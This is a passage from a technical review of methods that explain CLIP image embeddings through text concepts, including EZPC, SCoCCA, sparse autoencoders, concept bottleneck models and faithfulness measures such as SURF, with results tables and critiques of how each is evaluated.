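| None | 67.1% | 0.539 |
| Rotation (GRACE) | 77.9% | 0.510 |
| Any linear map | 79.9% | 0.483 |
| Small neural network | 80.4% | 0.479 |

More freedom improves the reconstructions but makes the weights less meaningful. The rotation achieves most of the improvement in reconstruction with about half of the loss in correlation.

### Learning concepts that reproduce CLIP's predictions

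EZPC, the method of Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, explains why an image matches a class name instead of rebuilding the image embedding. It starts with a matrix $\Phi$ whose columns are the text embeddings of several thousand phrases, such as "a red head" or "large wings", which GPT-3 wrote for the classes. It learns a matrix $A$ of the same size, and scores image $v$ against class name $t$ by

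$$(vA) \cdot (tA) = \sum_j (v \cdot a_j)(t \cdot a_j)$$

where $a_j$ is the direction for concept $j$. Each term is one concept's share of the score, and it is large when both the image and the class name match the concept. The explanation lists the ten largest terms. Because the class name contributes too, the list can include things that aren't in the picture: "a hammock" appears among the top concepts for a photograph of the sea.

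Training combines two losses. A matching loss keeps $A$ close to $\Phi$, and a reconstruction loss, with weight $\lambda$, makes the probabilities over classes resemble CLIP's. Without training, accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet is about 1%, probably because the phrases' embeddings are similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.69. Summed over 4,751 phrases, the direction they share counts roughly 2,000 times as much as an average other direction, so mostly the same classes get the highest scores whatever the image shows.

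The table compares the trained method, EZPC, with CLIP's ResNet-50 model. Ozdemir and colleagues train on 80% of each dataset's classes. Accuracy is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on classes seen in training and the accuracy on unseen classes. Agreement is the share of images for which EZPC and CLIP choose the same class.

| Dataset | CLIP accuracy | EZPC accuracy | SpLiCE accuracy | EZPC's agreement with CLIP |
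|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 40.8% | 40.3% | 27.0% | 80.26% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 69.3% | 68.2% | 38.9% | 92.92% |
| CUB (bird species) | 47.4% | 46.5% | 7.0% | 84.03% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 53.0% | 48.1% | 30.0% | 72.37% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 36.2% | 35.2% | 28.2% | 79.92% |

On CIFAR-100, the accuracies of EZPC and CLIP differ by half a point, but their predictions differ for one image in five. On the full ImageNet, their predictions differ for more than one image in four, and in those cases EZPC explains a decision that CLIP didn't make.

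EZPC is almost as fast as CLIP alone, taking 5.90 milliseconds per image compared with 5.77. Ozdemir and colleagues report 338.51 milliseconds for SpLiCE and attribute the delay to its per-image optimization. However, they measured only 4.50 milliseconds for SpLiCE's decomposition step, so most of the delay must come from something else in the software.

The concept names are the method's weak point. The score can be written as $vAA^{\top}t^{\top}$, which depends on $A$ only through the product $AA^{\top}$. Swapping the columns for "feathers" and "wheels" leaves that product unchanged, as does any rotation of the concepts among themselves, so testing predictions can't show that a column has the right name. Any $A$ for which $AA^{\top}$ is a multiple of the identity matrix ranks the classes exactly as CLIP does. With the reconstruction loss alone, EZPC matched CLIP's 69.3% on the 100-class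 subset. Only the matching loss ties a column to its phrase, and raising $\lambda$ to 100 brought unrelated concepts into the explanations.

Ozdemir and colleagues argue that the learned directions keep their meaning because their average cosine similarity with the original phrases is 0.65. But two different phrases have an average similarity of 0.69, so by this measure a learned direction is no closer to its original phrase than two different phrases are to each other. A more informative check would subtract the averages and count how often a direction's nearest phrase is its own.

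Removing the ten largest terms from the score changed the prediction for 16.9% of images, compared with 1.4% for ten random terms. Some difference is inevitable, because the removed terms are the ones that contribute most to the chosen class. The other 83% of predictions stayed the same without any of the concepts that a user would see. An average image activates 490 concepts, so ten of them are a small part of the explanation.

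### Finding directions that images and texts share

GRACE and EZPC start from words, whereas *SCoCCA* (Gordon, Levi and Gilboa, 2026) finds directions from paired image and text embeddings and then names them. It uses canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method from 1936 that finds one direction among the images and one among the texts, chosen so that an image's position along the first best predicts its text's position along the second. The method then finds further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Unlike PCA, it would not pick out brightness in a set of photographs that vary a lot in brightness if their texts never mention it.

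The solution needs no gradual training. With $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ for the covariance matrices of the centred image and text embeddings, and $\Sigma_{XY}$ for the covariance between them, it comes from the singular value decomposition of

$$\Sigma_X^{-1/2}\, \Sigma_{XY}\, \Sigma_Y^{-1/2}$$

The outer factors even out the variance within each kind of embedding, so that a direction can't win just because it varies a lot.

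To name the directions, Gordon and colleagues compute the average image embedding of each of 500 ImageNet classes and assign each direction to one class to maximize the total similarity. This gives every direction a name, even if its best available match is poor. They learn only the dictionary in advance, so they still solve a Lasso problem for each new image, as SpLiCE does, but they allow negative weights.

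| Measure, for ViT-L/14 | SCoCCA | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the reconstruction | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Zero-shot accuracy (CLIP: 75%) | 74% | 48% |
| Fall in a class's probability when its concept is removed | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Share of squared weight in the ten largest concepts | 30% | 89% |

The near-perfect reconstruction comes with long descriptions. Accuracy is best when about half the weights are zero, which leaves about 250 directions per image. The removal test also favours SCoCCA because its dictionary has one direction per class. SpLiCE's dictionary has more than 15,000 overlapping entries, so part of a removed concept remains in the entries for other words.

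The larger loss is in the range of concepts SCoCCA can name. All 500 names are ImageNet classes, so it can describe a picture as partly microwave and partly traffic light, but not as red, striped or indoors.

### Learning the directions first and naming them afterwards

A sparse autoencoder drops the requirement that directions correspond to words at all. It is a small network that learns to rebuild embeddings from a few active units:

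$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E z + b), \qquad \hat{z} = \sum_j s_j d_j$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between $\hat{z}$ and $z$, plus a penalty on the activations $s_j$ that keeps most of them at zero. The directions $d_j$ usually outnumber the dimensions of the embedding, and training adjusts them to best reconstruct the data.

DN-CBM (Discover-then-Name Concept Bottleneck Model, 2024) trains an autoencoder once on CLIP's embeddings of a large set of images. It then names each of the autoencoder's directions with the word whose text embedding is most similar, chosen from a list such as 20,000 common English words. For each new task, it trains only a linear classifier on the autoencoder's activations. This description follows Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*.

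Using learned directions instead of fixed ones can move errors from the reconstruction to the names, where they are harder to detect. Suppose CLIP has a direction for snow-covered roofs and the vocabulary has no phrase for them. SpLiCE would approximate the direction with "snow" and "roof", leaving a reconstruction error that a user can measure. A sparse autoencoder could learn the direction exactly but name it "chalet". The description would then be misleading, and a user could not detect this from the reconstruction score. Reporting each direction's similarity to its chosen word would at least flag the worst names.

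Learned directions are also unstable. Rocchi and colleagues point out that small changes in sparsity, dictionary size or starting values can produce very different dictionaries with similar reconstruction error. If two training runs divide the same embeddings into different concepts, it's impossible to tell from the data alone which division is CLIP's own.

### Comparing dictionaries as cones

To compare fixed and learned dictionaries, Rocchi and colleagues look at the set of vectors that each can build with nonnegative weights:

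$$\mathcal{C}_D = \Big\{ \sum_j \alpha_j d_j \; : \; \alpha_j \ge 0 \Big\}$$

They call this set a concept cone. A vocabulary fixes the cone in advance, while a sparse autoencoder learns one that fits the data. A researcher can then check whether a learned cone contains the directions of concepts that people defined.

Rocchi and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and DINOv2, not on CLIP. As a reference, they used a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that scores human-defined concepts and predicts the class from those scores. They rebuilt each reference direction from a few autoencoder directions and computed coverage, the share of the reference direction's squared length that they recovered. They also measured how well the autoencoder's activations predicted the reference model's concept scores across images.

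Coverage was misleading on its own. For the vision transformer on ImageNet, a trained autoencoder had a coverage of 0.01, while an untrained, random one had 0.91. Yet the trained activations explained 76% of the variance in the concept scores, compared with 20% for the random ones. Random directions spread out, so combining them with nonnegative weights reaches almost all of the space, while trained directions cluster where the data is. In two dimensions, for example, two directions at right angles can build only a quarter of the plane with nonnegative weights, but three directions spaced 120 degrees apart can build all of it.

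Bhalla and colleagues' test with random vectors showed that word vocabularies have the same problem. Prediction is also an unreliable test on some datasets, such as the bird photographs of CUB, where even random autoencoders explained 71% to 85% of the variance in the concept scores.

Larger dictionaries and more active directions improved both coverage and prediction, but individual directions then matched individual human concepts less well. Rocchi and colleagues found the best balance with about twice as many directions as the representation has dimensions. In GRACE's experiment with maps, too, a closer fit to the model made the separate parts harder to name.

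### Directions that occur in only one modality

Image embeddings may contain directions that have no counterpart among text embeddings. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for such directions by training sparse autoencoders on image and caption embeddings from six models, including CLIP and OpenCLIP. They assume that a concept shared by images and texts should have the same energy (average squared activation) in both. For example, "dog" should have the same energy in both, unlike a direction for how a photograph is cropped.

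An ordinary autoencoder may split a shared concept into one direction for images and another for texts. To discourage this, Dhimoïla and colleagues add a small reward when an image and its caption activate the same directions. This criterion is stricter than the assumption that a shared direction has equal energy on images and texts. A direction that activated on half the images and half the captions, but never on both members of a pair, would meet the equal-energy assumption but would not be rewarded.

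Rewarding shared directions might create them where none exist. Dhimoïla and colleagues checked this on artificial data with known concepts. When images and texts used identical directions for shared concepts, the reward raised the accuracy of matching learned concepts to true ones from 0.29 to 0.52. When the directions differed, the autoencoders with and without the reward both scored about 0.82, so the reward did no harm.

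In the real models, they report that the shared directions account for all of the match between images and texts, while directions active in only one modality account for the modality gap. Removing the single-modality directions closed the gap without hurting performance. *Two Effects, One Trigger* had earlier removed the few dimensions that seemed to drive the gap, but performance fell and a wide gap remained. Their finding about the shared directions conflicts with the Kempner Institute's study of the same kind of embedding, which attributed the connection between images and texts to directions that activate mostly for images or mostly for texts. The two studies trained their autoencoders differently, and because learned dictionaries are so unstable, that may be enough to explain the disagreement.

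If Dhimoïla and colleagues are right, word-based reconstructions will always have some error, because image-only directions contain information that captions don't express. This would also help explain why SpLiCE's reconstructions classify images well despite resembling the original embeddings poorly, since matching an image to a class name needs only the shared directions. With a sparse autoencoder trained on images alone, the risk is false names, because DN-CBM's naming step assigns the nearest word to every direction, including those that no text activates. Checking whether captions containing the assigned word activate the direction would identify many of these false names.

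## Whether a similarity score shows that the named concept is present

SpLiCE's word lists, EZPC's explanations and the names of learned directions all rely on the assumption that an image's similarity to a phrase indicates what the image shows. This assumption is most explicit in concept bottleneck models, which choose a class from concept scores alone. Early versions needed people to label the concepts in every training image. CLIP seems to remove that work, because the score for "red beak" can be the cosine similarity between the image embedding and the embedding of the phrase. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) lists 29 concept-based methods, 28 of which use CLIP.

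CLIP's training only weakly supports the assumption that a high similarity score means the named concept is present, because few captions mention whether a bird's beak is in view. CLIP could give "red beak" a high score for every photograph of a cardinal, including those where the beak is hidden, and its training loss would be almost as low as if the score depended on the beak being visible.

### Images of one class with and without the concept

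Kazmierczak and colleagues tested this by comparing images of the same class with and without the concept. For each concept they collected three groups of images, which for "tail" were tiger cats with a visible tail, tiger cats without one, and gondolas. They did this for ten concepts from ImageNet, ten from the bird photographs of CUB and nine from MonumAI, a set of 908 photographs of monuments with labelled architectural features. The table gives the average scores, which appear to be cosine similarities multiplied by 100.

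| | MonumAI | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual class, concept visible | 18.16 | 15.58 | 19.35 |
| Usual class, concept not visible | 18.09 | 15.61 | 19.18 |
| Other class, concept absent | 16.71 | 12.73 | 14.82 |
| Cases where images without the concept scored higher | 40% | 50% | 40% |

On ImageNet, images that show the concept score 4.53 higher than images of the unrelated class. Images of the usual class that don't show the concept still score 4.36 higher, which is 96% of that difference. The figure is 95% for monuments, and for birds, images of the usual class score slightly higher without the concept than with it. Kazmierczak and colleagues call this concept hallucination, meaning that the score is high even though the context merely suggests the concept.

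The percentages in the last row compare group averages, so they don't measure how often a single image's score would mislead. For individual images, the paper reports the AUC, which is the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image of the same class without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and the results were 0.550 for monuments, 0.485 for birds and 0.495 for ImageNet.

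The bird results are the weakest of the three. Their labels come from Grounding DINO, a detector that searches an image for whatever a text names. One of the concepts is "brown or grayish body" for the whip-poor-will. Photographs of that bird almost always show its body, so many of the "absent" labels are probably detection errors. The researchers also note that images without a concept include more close-ups, which tend to raise the score and could hide a real response to the concept. Painting over the tail in a photograph and scoring the photograph again would avoid this problem.

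Their proposed repair, CHILI, uses the head and patch contributions described earlier. For a given concept, each head has a map of how much each patch adds to the score. CHILI smooths the map to remove isolated outlier tokens, then gives head $h$ of layer $l$ the weight

$$w_{l,h} = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - e^{-\alpha\, \mathrm{IoU}}\right]$$

where IoU is the overlap between the head's map and the true outline of a concept, averaged over training images that have outlines, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The new score is the weighted sum over all heads and patches. Heads whose maps tend to land on the named part count for more.

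This raised the AUC to 0.587 for monuments, 0.533 for birds and 0.596 for ImageNet, which is still close to chance. This may be because the formula gives each head one weight for all concepts, so a head that is good at finding wheels keeps its influence on the score for "tail". The sum also still includes every patch, so a cat's whiskers can add to the score for "tail". CHILI did improve the maps, from 57.1 to 60.2 mIoU for whole objects and from 46.2 to 47.7 for parts. Classifiers that used its scores lost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

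### Dominant colours, neighbouring parts and written words

Even when a concept names only a colour and a body part, CLIP may get the colour from the rest of the animal. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared the scores of OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 with expert labels. For one partly orange bird, seven of the eight highest-scoring concepts described a body part as orange: the bill, upper tail, throat, breast, forehead, wing and upper body. The eighth was "a black coloured throat", though the throat was also listed as orange.

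Scores for parts that usually appear together also rise and fall together. In *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026), the scores for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" are strongly correlated over photographs of cats, dogs and cars. The score for "tail" is high even when only a cat's face is in the picture. The correlation alone would not show this error, since animals with visible hair often do have visible tails.

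*CHOQOLATE* accepts this overlap and merges correlated concepts into a few groups, usually eight. Each group's value is a weighted sum of single scores, pairwise minimums and pairwise maximums. The maximum suits interchangeable concepts because a high score for either one is enough to make it high. A group of "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" describes what the scores measure more accurately than any one of those words, but a user can't learn from it whether a tail is visible. Eight groups are also too few for fine distinctions, such as those between CUB's 200 bird species, where accuracy was 34.2%.

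Written words in an image can also cause false scores. If writing "Goose" across a photograph of a cat can change the predicted class, a sign with the words "red beak" can presumably raise the score for red beaks. Suppressing the attention heads that respond to text should reduce this effect.

### Scores on different scales

A single cutoff for "present" can't work for every concept. In the within-class test, monuments of the wrong style, which lacked the named architectural feature, had an average similarity score of 16.71, while birds that did show the named feature averaged 15.58. With a cutoff of 16, the average monument score would wrongly count as "present" and the average bird score as "absent".

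Ranking the concepts for one image has the same problem. In Selvaraj and colleagues' example, the highest-scoring of 85 animal attributes for a chimpanzee include "hooves", "tusks" and "horns", each with a score of 0.012 or 0.013. These scores seem to be scaled to sum to 1, in which case 85 equal scores would be 0.0118 each. The order therefore depends on tiny differences, which could easily come from the phrases and have little to do with the chimpanzee.

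The usual response is to compare different images' scores for the same concept. *CHOQOLATE* rescales each concept's scores so that the lowest in the training set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Suppose the scores for "feathers" run from 0.22 to 0.30 and those for "red beak" from 0.16 to 0.24. An image that scores 0.24 for "feathers" and 0.22 for "red beak" seems to match "feathers" better. After rescaling, its scores are 0.25 for "feathers" and 0.75 for "red beak".

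Rescaling of this kind can't fix the within-class failure, because it never changes the order of images within a concept, so an AUC of 0.495 stays at 0.495. It also gives some image a 1 even if no image in the collection shows the concept. Fitting a curve from scores to the probability that the concept is present would fix this second problem, but if the curve always rises, the order of the images would still not change. Centring the embeddings, as SpLiCE does to address the modality gap, removes an offset that all images share, but there is no particular reason to expect it to separate hidden tails from visible ones.

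### Fine-tuning on a few concept labels

Selvaraj and colleagues measured how often CLIP's concept scores agree with the expert labels, and how well a linear classifier trained on those scores predicts the class. They then trained a small extra layer that takes the average of the image's patch tokens and adds a correction to each concept score. Training this layer needed only 8 to 10 concept-labelled images per class.

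| Dataset | Number of concepts | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (bird species) | 312 | 24.43% → 63.53% | 75.84% → 81.45% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 85 | 49.02% → 81.13% | 90.14% → 93.2% |
| RIVAL | 18 | 58.85% → 77.48% | 95.63% → 98.47% |

The 24.43% concept accuracy is hard to interpret because the paper gives no formula for it. CUB has many colour attributes for each body part, and a bird shows only a few of them, so if accuracy were simply the share of correct yes-or-no answers, always answering "absent" would score far above 24%.

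A second measurement suggests that much of the error comes from the scale of the scores. The average distance between an image's 312 concept scores and its expert labels was 14.04 before fine-tuning and 3.22 after. If the labels are 0 or 1, scoring every attribute 0.5 would give a distance of 8.83, so before fine-tuning, CLIP's scores, as the researchers scaled them, were farther from the labels than a constant score would be. Confusing one bird's attributes with another's can't explain that on its own.

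The improvement may also depend more on the image's class than it appears to. One term of the training loss makes the concept scores of images in the same class similar and pushes the scores of different classes apart. This helps if the labels give every cardinal a red beak, but it would also train the model to give a high red-beak score to a cardinal whose head is behind a branch. Comparing the fine-tuned scores on images of one class with and without the concept would show whether the scores depend on the beak itself, but the paper doesn't include such a test.

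### Why classifiers work with the wrong concepts

A classifier can identify 76% of birds correctly even when most of its concepts are wrong. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) explain this with an extreme case in which they replace the named concepts with random directions. On CIFAR-100, the resulting classifiers were nearly as accurate as those that used the same number of named concepts.

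This works because enough scores of any kind determine the original vector. Suppose an image's representation is $(x, y)$, and two meaningless "concepts" compute $2x + y$ and $x - y$. Adding the two scores and dividing by 3 gives $x$, and $y$ follows. A linear classifier can build this calculation into its weights and classify as if it had received the representation directly. Real representations have many more dimensions, but they vary mostly within a smaller space, so fewer scores than dimensions can be enough.

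Schmalwasser and colleagues used generated pictures of shapes with known colours and textures to see what the concepts themselves contribute. They trained concept scores on labels from several sources, then measured class accuracy both with a classifier trained on the scores and with the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes. Guessing among the 36 classes gives about 3% accuracy.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Trained classifier | Correct rule |
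|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP similarities | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 similarities | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO detections | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier is almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy doesn't show the differences between them. Concept accuracy can also mislead. Grounding DINO probably reaches 85% because it rarely detects anything and most concepts are absent from any one picture. If so, the correct rule has almost no detected concepts to use.

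The first row shows that errors in the labels aren't always harmful. Let $\tilde{c}(x)$ be the label that the model trains on, $c^*(x)$ the true label and $f(x)$ the image's representation. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that, for standard losses, training on the wrong labels still gives the best concept scores if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\tilde{c}(x) - c^*(x))\, f(x)^{\top}\right] = 0$$

Labelling errors average out over many images if they are unrelated to anything the network represents. But if a labeller reports "boat" whenever an image contains water, its errors correlate with the network's direction for water, and the learned "boat" direction will tilt towards water however many images are used. CLIP's similarity scores tend to follow the class, which is an error of this second kind. The 56% was measured on plain shapes on a white background, which are unlike most of CLIP's training images,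 so it shouldn't be applied to photographs.

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, separate the requirement that a model detect each concept correctly from the requirement that the concept's score carry no other information. They call a violation of the second requirement leakage. Early in training, a model that classified news articles with pictures gave different "athletic performance" scores to articles on food, music and technology, though none of these topics has much to do with athletics. The final classifier could use those differences to tell the three topics apart.

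They measure a concept's leakage as

$$\frac{I_{\text{model}} - I_{\text{ref}}}{H}$$

and count negative values as zero. Here $H$ is the uncertainty about the class, $I_{\text{model}}$ is how much of it the model's score for the concept removes, and $I_{\text{ref}}$ is how much a reference score removes. With four equally common classes, $H$ is 2 bits. If the reference score removes 0.8 bits and the model's score removes 1.4, the leakage is 0.3. Adding this quantity to the training loss, along with a more flexible final layer, reduced average leakage on the news data from 0.388 for a standard method to 0.005, at a cost of 0.4 points of accuracy.

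They also replaced the model's concept scores with the reference scores, as a user would when correcting a mistake. Their model's accuracy rose consistently, while one competitor's fell, presumably because the corrections erased information that its classifier relied on.

However, the reference scores for the news pictures are also CLIP similarities. If CLIP's score for "stadium" is high for every sports picture, with or without a stadium, that association is part of $I_{\text{ref}}$ and doesn't count as leakage. Good detection here means that the model reproduces CLIP's scores. These results are evidence about how the classifier uses its scores, but they don't show whether the concepts are present in the pictures.

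### Information that the text fails to read

If the similarity score for "red beak" fails to distinguish photographs with a visible beak from those without one, there are two possible explanations. The image embedding may not record whether the beak is visible, or it may record this along a direction that barely affects the similarity with the embedding of "red beak". A simplified example of the second case is an embedding with one coordinate for "cardinal", one for "red" and one for whether the beak is visible. A photograph with the beak is (0.7, 0.7, 0.14) and one without it is (0.7, 0.7, −0.14). If the text embedding is (0.6, 0.8, 0), both photographs score 0.98, although a classifier that uses the third coordinate would separate them perfectly.

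*CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) gives a clear case of the second explanation. It tested whether CLIP could match an image of two objects to the correct caption, such as "red cube and blue sphere", over the same caption with the colours swapped. On three sets of generated images, CLIP was right 50% to 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it treated each caption as an unordered bag of words.

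They then trained linear classifiers, known as probes, on the image embeddings alone to predict the colour or other attribute of a given object. The probes were right 95% to 99% of the time on combinations of attribute and object that were not in their training data. Guessing would give 12% or 25%, but a probe given only the two colours in the scene could get about half the answers right. As a stricter control, the researchers trained an encoder to record which attributes were present without linking them to objects. Probes on its image embeddings reached 66%, compared with 96% for CLIP on the same kind of scene. So CLIP's embeddings record which object has which colour, though accuracy fell to about 60% in crowded scenes.

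Because the embeddings already contained this information, Koishigarina and colleagues tried to make the similarity score reflect it. They left CLIP unchanged and multiplied every text embedding by a single learned matrix, which they trained using swapped captions as wrong answers. Accuracy at choosing the right caption rose to between 94% and 97% on the generated scenes. The gains were smaller on real photographs, from 62% to 74% on one test with swapped captions and from 63% to 69% on another. Accuracy at naming single objects fell slightly.

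The result may not hold for red beaks, because linking a colour to one of two large objects is a different task from noticing a small part, and CLIP may well discard small parts. The same method would show whether CLIP encodes a given concept, by training a probe on images of one class with and without it. If the probe succeeds where the phrase fails, a better text direction could improve the score. If the probe fails too, calibrating the score or rewording the phrase won't help.

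### Reading labels chosen by similarity

TextSpan, SITH and SpLiCE choose their words by the same comparison with text embeddings, so the words have the same faults. If a head's output varies along the text direction of "red beak", the head may respond to red beaks, to cardinals or to anything mostly red. Labels for the whole picture, such as its main colour, its setting or the kind of animal in it, are more reliable than labels for parts, because the errors above are mostly cases of mistaking the whole for the part. In SpLiCE's description of a cat looking at a bathtub, "shampoo" is better read as "bathroom" than as evidence of a bottle in the picture.

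The absence of a word from a head's list is also weak evidence that the head lacks the concept. A head may carry information about both position and number even if its list mentions neither. To test whether a head responds to a particular part of an object, a researcher can compare its outputs for images of one class with and without that part. This requires a few dozen labelled photographs and no text embeddings.

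## Testing whether a text description is faithful and complete

Researchers call a description of CLIP faithful for at least five different reasons:

- The parts add up to the embedding.
- The words rebuild the vector that they describe.
- The rebuilt vector gives the same predictions.
- The chosen words do better than other words would.
- Changing a named part changes the behaviour that its name suggests.

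A description can have some of these properties and lack the others, so each needs its own test.

### Whether the parts add up

The test for layers, heads and patches checks that nothing is missing by comparing the sum of their contributions with the embedding that the network produces. The two match because Gandelsman and colleagues derived the contributions from the network's own equations.

Checking that the components add up to the image representation doesn't show that they are meaningful units. The vector (4, 3) is the sum of (3, 1) and (1, 2), but also of (10, −5) and (−6, 8). Attention heads are a better choice than an arbitrary split because the network computes each head's output separately, but we know that from the architecture, not from this check.

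The second-order effects of neurons are incomplete by design because they leave out every route from a neuron to the output that passes through more than one later component. They can still describe part of what a neuron does.

### Whether the words rebuild the vector

The usual measure is the cosine similarity between the original vector and the weighted sum of word embeddings. A high score shows that the word embeddings can approximate the vector, but not that the words' meanings matter, because a large pool of random vectors can approximate it too. SpLiCE's words score only slightly higher than random vectors.

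A better reconstruction can come with a worse description. When Bhalla and colleagues allowed negative weights in SpLiCE, the cosine similarity rose marginally, but SpLiCE's words matched the words in people's captions less well, because the negative weights often went to concepts that weren't in the picture. They measured the mismatch by finding the word in either list that was farthest from every word in the other list.

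### Whether the predictions stay the same

Most papers test a description by replacing the original vectors with reconstructions and measuring zero-shot accuracy, usually on ImageNet. If accuracy stays about the same, the description contains enough information to separate the classes, but the test doesn't measure whether it preserves any other information.

Suppose an image embedding is (0.6, 0.2, 0.7). The first two coordinates separate dogs from cats, and the third represents sepia tones. If the embeddings of "dog" and "cat" both have 0 in the third coordinate, the reconstruction (0.6, 0.2, 0) gives the same dog-or-cat prediction. But its cosine similarity with the original is 0.67, and a description based on it would omit the sepia tones.

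ImageNet is less extreme than this, because 1,000 class names can have embeddings that span the whole joint space. But accuracy changes only when a different class gets the highest score, so a reconstruction can contain many errors without affecting it. Tasks with few classes are even weaker tests. Zhao and colleagues rebuilt the embeddings of OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 from 50 learned directions instead of 512 dimensions. On Waterbirds, which has two classes, average accuracy rose from 84.8% to 85.5%.

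Accuracy also doesn't show how often the reconstruction and the original give the same answer. Two classifiers that are each right about 62% of images, roughly CLIP's ImageNet accuracy with ViT-B/32, could choose the same class for as few as 24% of them. It is therefore better to measure this agreement directly, as Peirone and colleagues did for GRACE and Ozdemir and colleagues for EZPC. The two measures can rank methods differently. On Charades-Ego, a set of videos labelled with 157 actions, SpLiCE scored 26.9 for action recognition and GRACE scored 26.0, but GRACE's agreement with the original embeddings was higher, at 35.2 compared with 29.7.

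### Checking the measures themselves

Even agreement on the top class can be misleading. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, studied methods that explain an ordinary image classifier with a few directions per class, called concepts, and a weight for each concept's importance. They argue that a reader can only connect such an explanation to a prediction by simple arithmetic, so a test should use the same arithmetic. Their measure, SURF, computes the score of class $i$ as

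$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, s_{i,k}$$

where $s_{i,k}$ is how strongly the image matches concept $k$ of that class and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is the concept's importance. It then turns the scores into probabilities $\hat{p}_i$ and compares them with the classifier's own probabilities $p_i$:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i |p_i - \hat{p}_i|$$

The error is 0 if all the probabilities match and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Suppose a classifier with 101 classes gives "dog" a probability of 0.95, while an explanation gives it 0.05 and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes. "Dog" still ranks first in the explanation, because each of the others gets only 0.0095, but the error is about 0.9.

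To check whether a measure works, Kumar and Ahuja applied it to explanations whose quality they knew. They started with a perfect explanation, the classifier's own final-layer weights, then randomized the importances, and finally the directions as well. A sound measure should show no error for the perfect explanation and more error after each randomization. The table compares SURF with the measures from two earlier methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP, on a ResNet-50 trained to recognize objects. The first three result columns give the share of images on which the explanation and the classifier agree about the top class.

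| Explanation | ICE's measure | ConceptSHAP's measure | SURF | SURF's probability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 9.0% | 100% | 0 |
| Random importances | 100% | 9.0% | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| Random importances and directions | 3.3% | 97.6% | 1.3% | 0.883 |

ICE's measure doesn't use the importances, so it can't detect when they are wrong. ConceptSHAP's measure trains a network with about a million parameters to turn concept scores back into the classifier's internal vector, and it gives almost perfect agreement even for meaningless directions. In SURF's results, agreement on the top class barely falls when the importances are random, but the probability error is nearly as high as for a completely random explanation.

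Kumar and Ahuja tested seven explanation methods with five concepts per class. Four of them agreed with the classifier's top class on at least 98.9% of images, but their probability errors ranged from 0.195 to 0.628. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven is faithful.

That conclusion depends partly on the scale of the importances. Multiplying them all by 0.1 would leave the order of the classes unchanged but flatten the probabilities and raise the error. Scale can't be the only problem, though, because the order of the classes was also poor, with a best rank correlation of 0.366 between the explanation's scores and the classifier's.

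These results are for ordinary classifiers, but the measure could be adapted to CLIP. In zero-shot classification, the embeddings of the class names serve as the final layer's weights, so a researcher could compare all class probabilities before and after replacing an image's embedding with SpLiCE's reconstruction.

Some newer measures need checking too. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose measuring how strongly a labeller's mistakes correlate with a network's activations, since mistakes unrelated to the activations average out in training. On their generated shapes, the average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so they prefer Grounding DINO on this measure. But the three labellers had ranked in the reverse order under the correct rule for turning concepts into classes. The correlation doesn't depend on the size of the errors, so it is of little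 use without also measuring that size.

### Whether other words would do as well

A score for a set of words means little without the same score for other words to compare it with. TextSpan's sentences kept more accuracy than random vectors or common words did, which shows that its pool of sentences is better than the other pools. This comparison doesn't show whether each head got the right sentences from the pool, which could be tested by shuffling the chosen sentences among heads.

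Adding words to the vocabulary can change which description is best. In the earlier SpLiCE example, the target is $z$ = (0.8, 0.6), the penalty $\lambda$ is 0.2, and the vocabulary has "dog" at (1, 0) and "grass" at (0, 1). The table shows the effect of adding "lawn" at (0.28, 0.96) or "dog park" at (0.8, 0.6).

| Vocabulary | Weights | Objective | Cosine similarity with $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog", "grass" | "dog" 0.6, "grass" 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.998 |
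| The same and "lawn" | "dog" 0.47, "lawn" 0.47 | 0.44 | 1.000 |
| The same and "dog park" | "dog park" 0.8 | 0.36 | 1.000 |

The image and CLIP are the same in all three rows, but the second row lacks "grass" and the third has neither of the original words. All three descriptions reconstruct the vector almost perfectly, so we can't tell from the reconstruction score which one is right.

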